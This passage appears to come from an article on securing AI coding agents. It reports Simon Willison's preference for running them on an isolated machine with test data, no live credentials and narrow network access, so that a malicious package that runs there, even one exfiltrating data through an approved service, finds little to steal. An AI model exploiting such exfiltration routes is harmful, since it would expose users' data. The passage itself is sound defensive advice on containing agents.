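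Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. For a coding agent, that could mean a separate machine with test data, no live credentials and network access only to the services the task needs. The malicious package might still run there, and might even send something out through an approved service, but the machine would hold little worth stealing.
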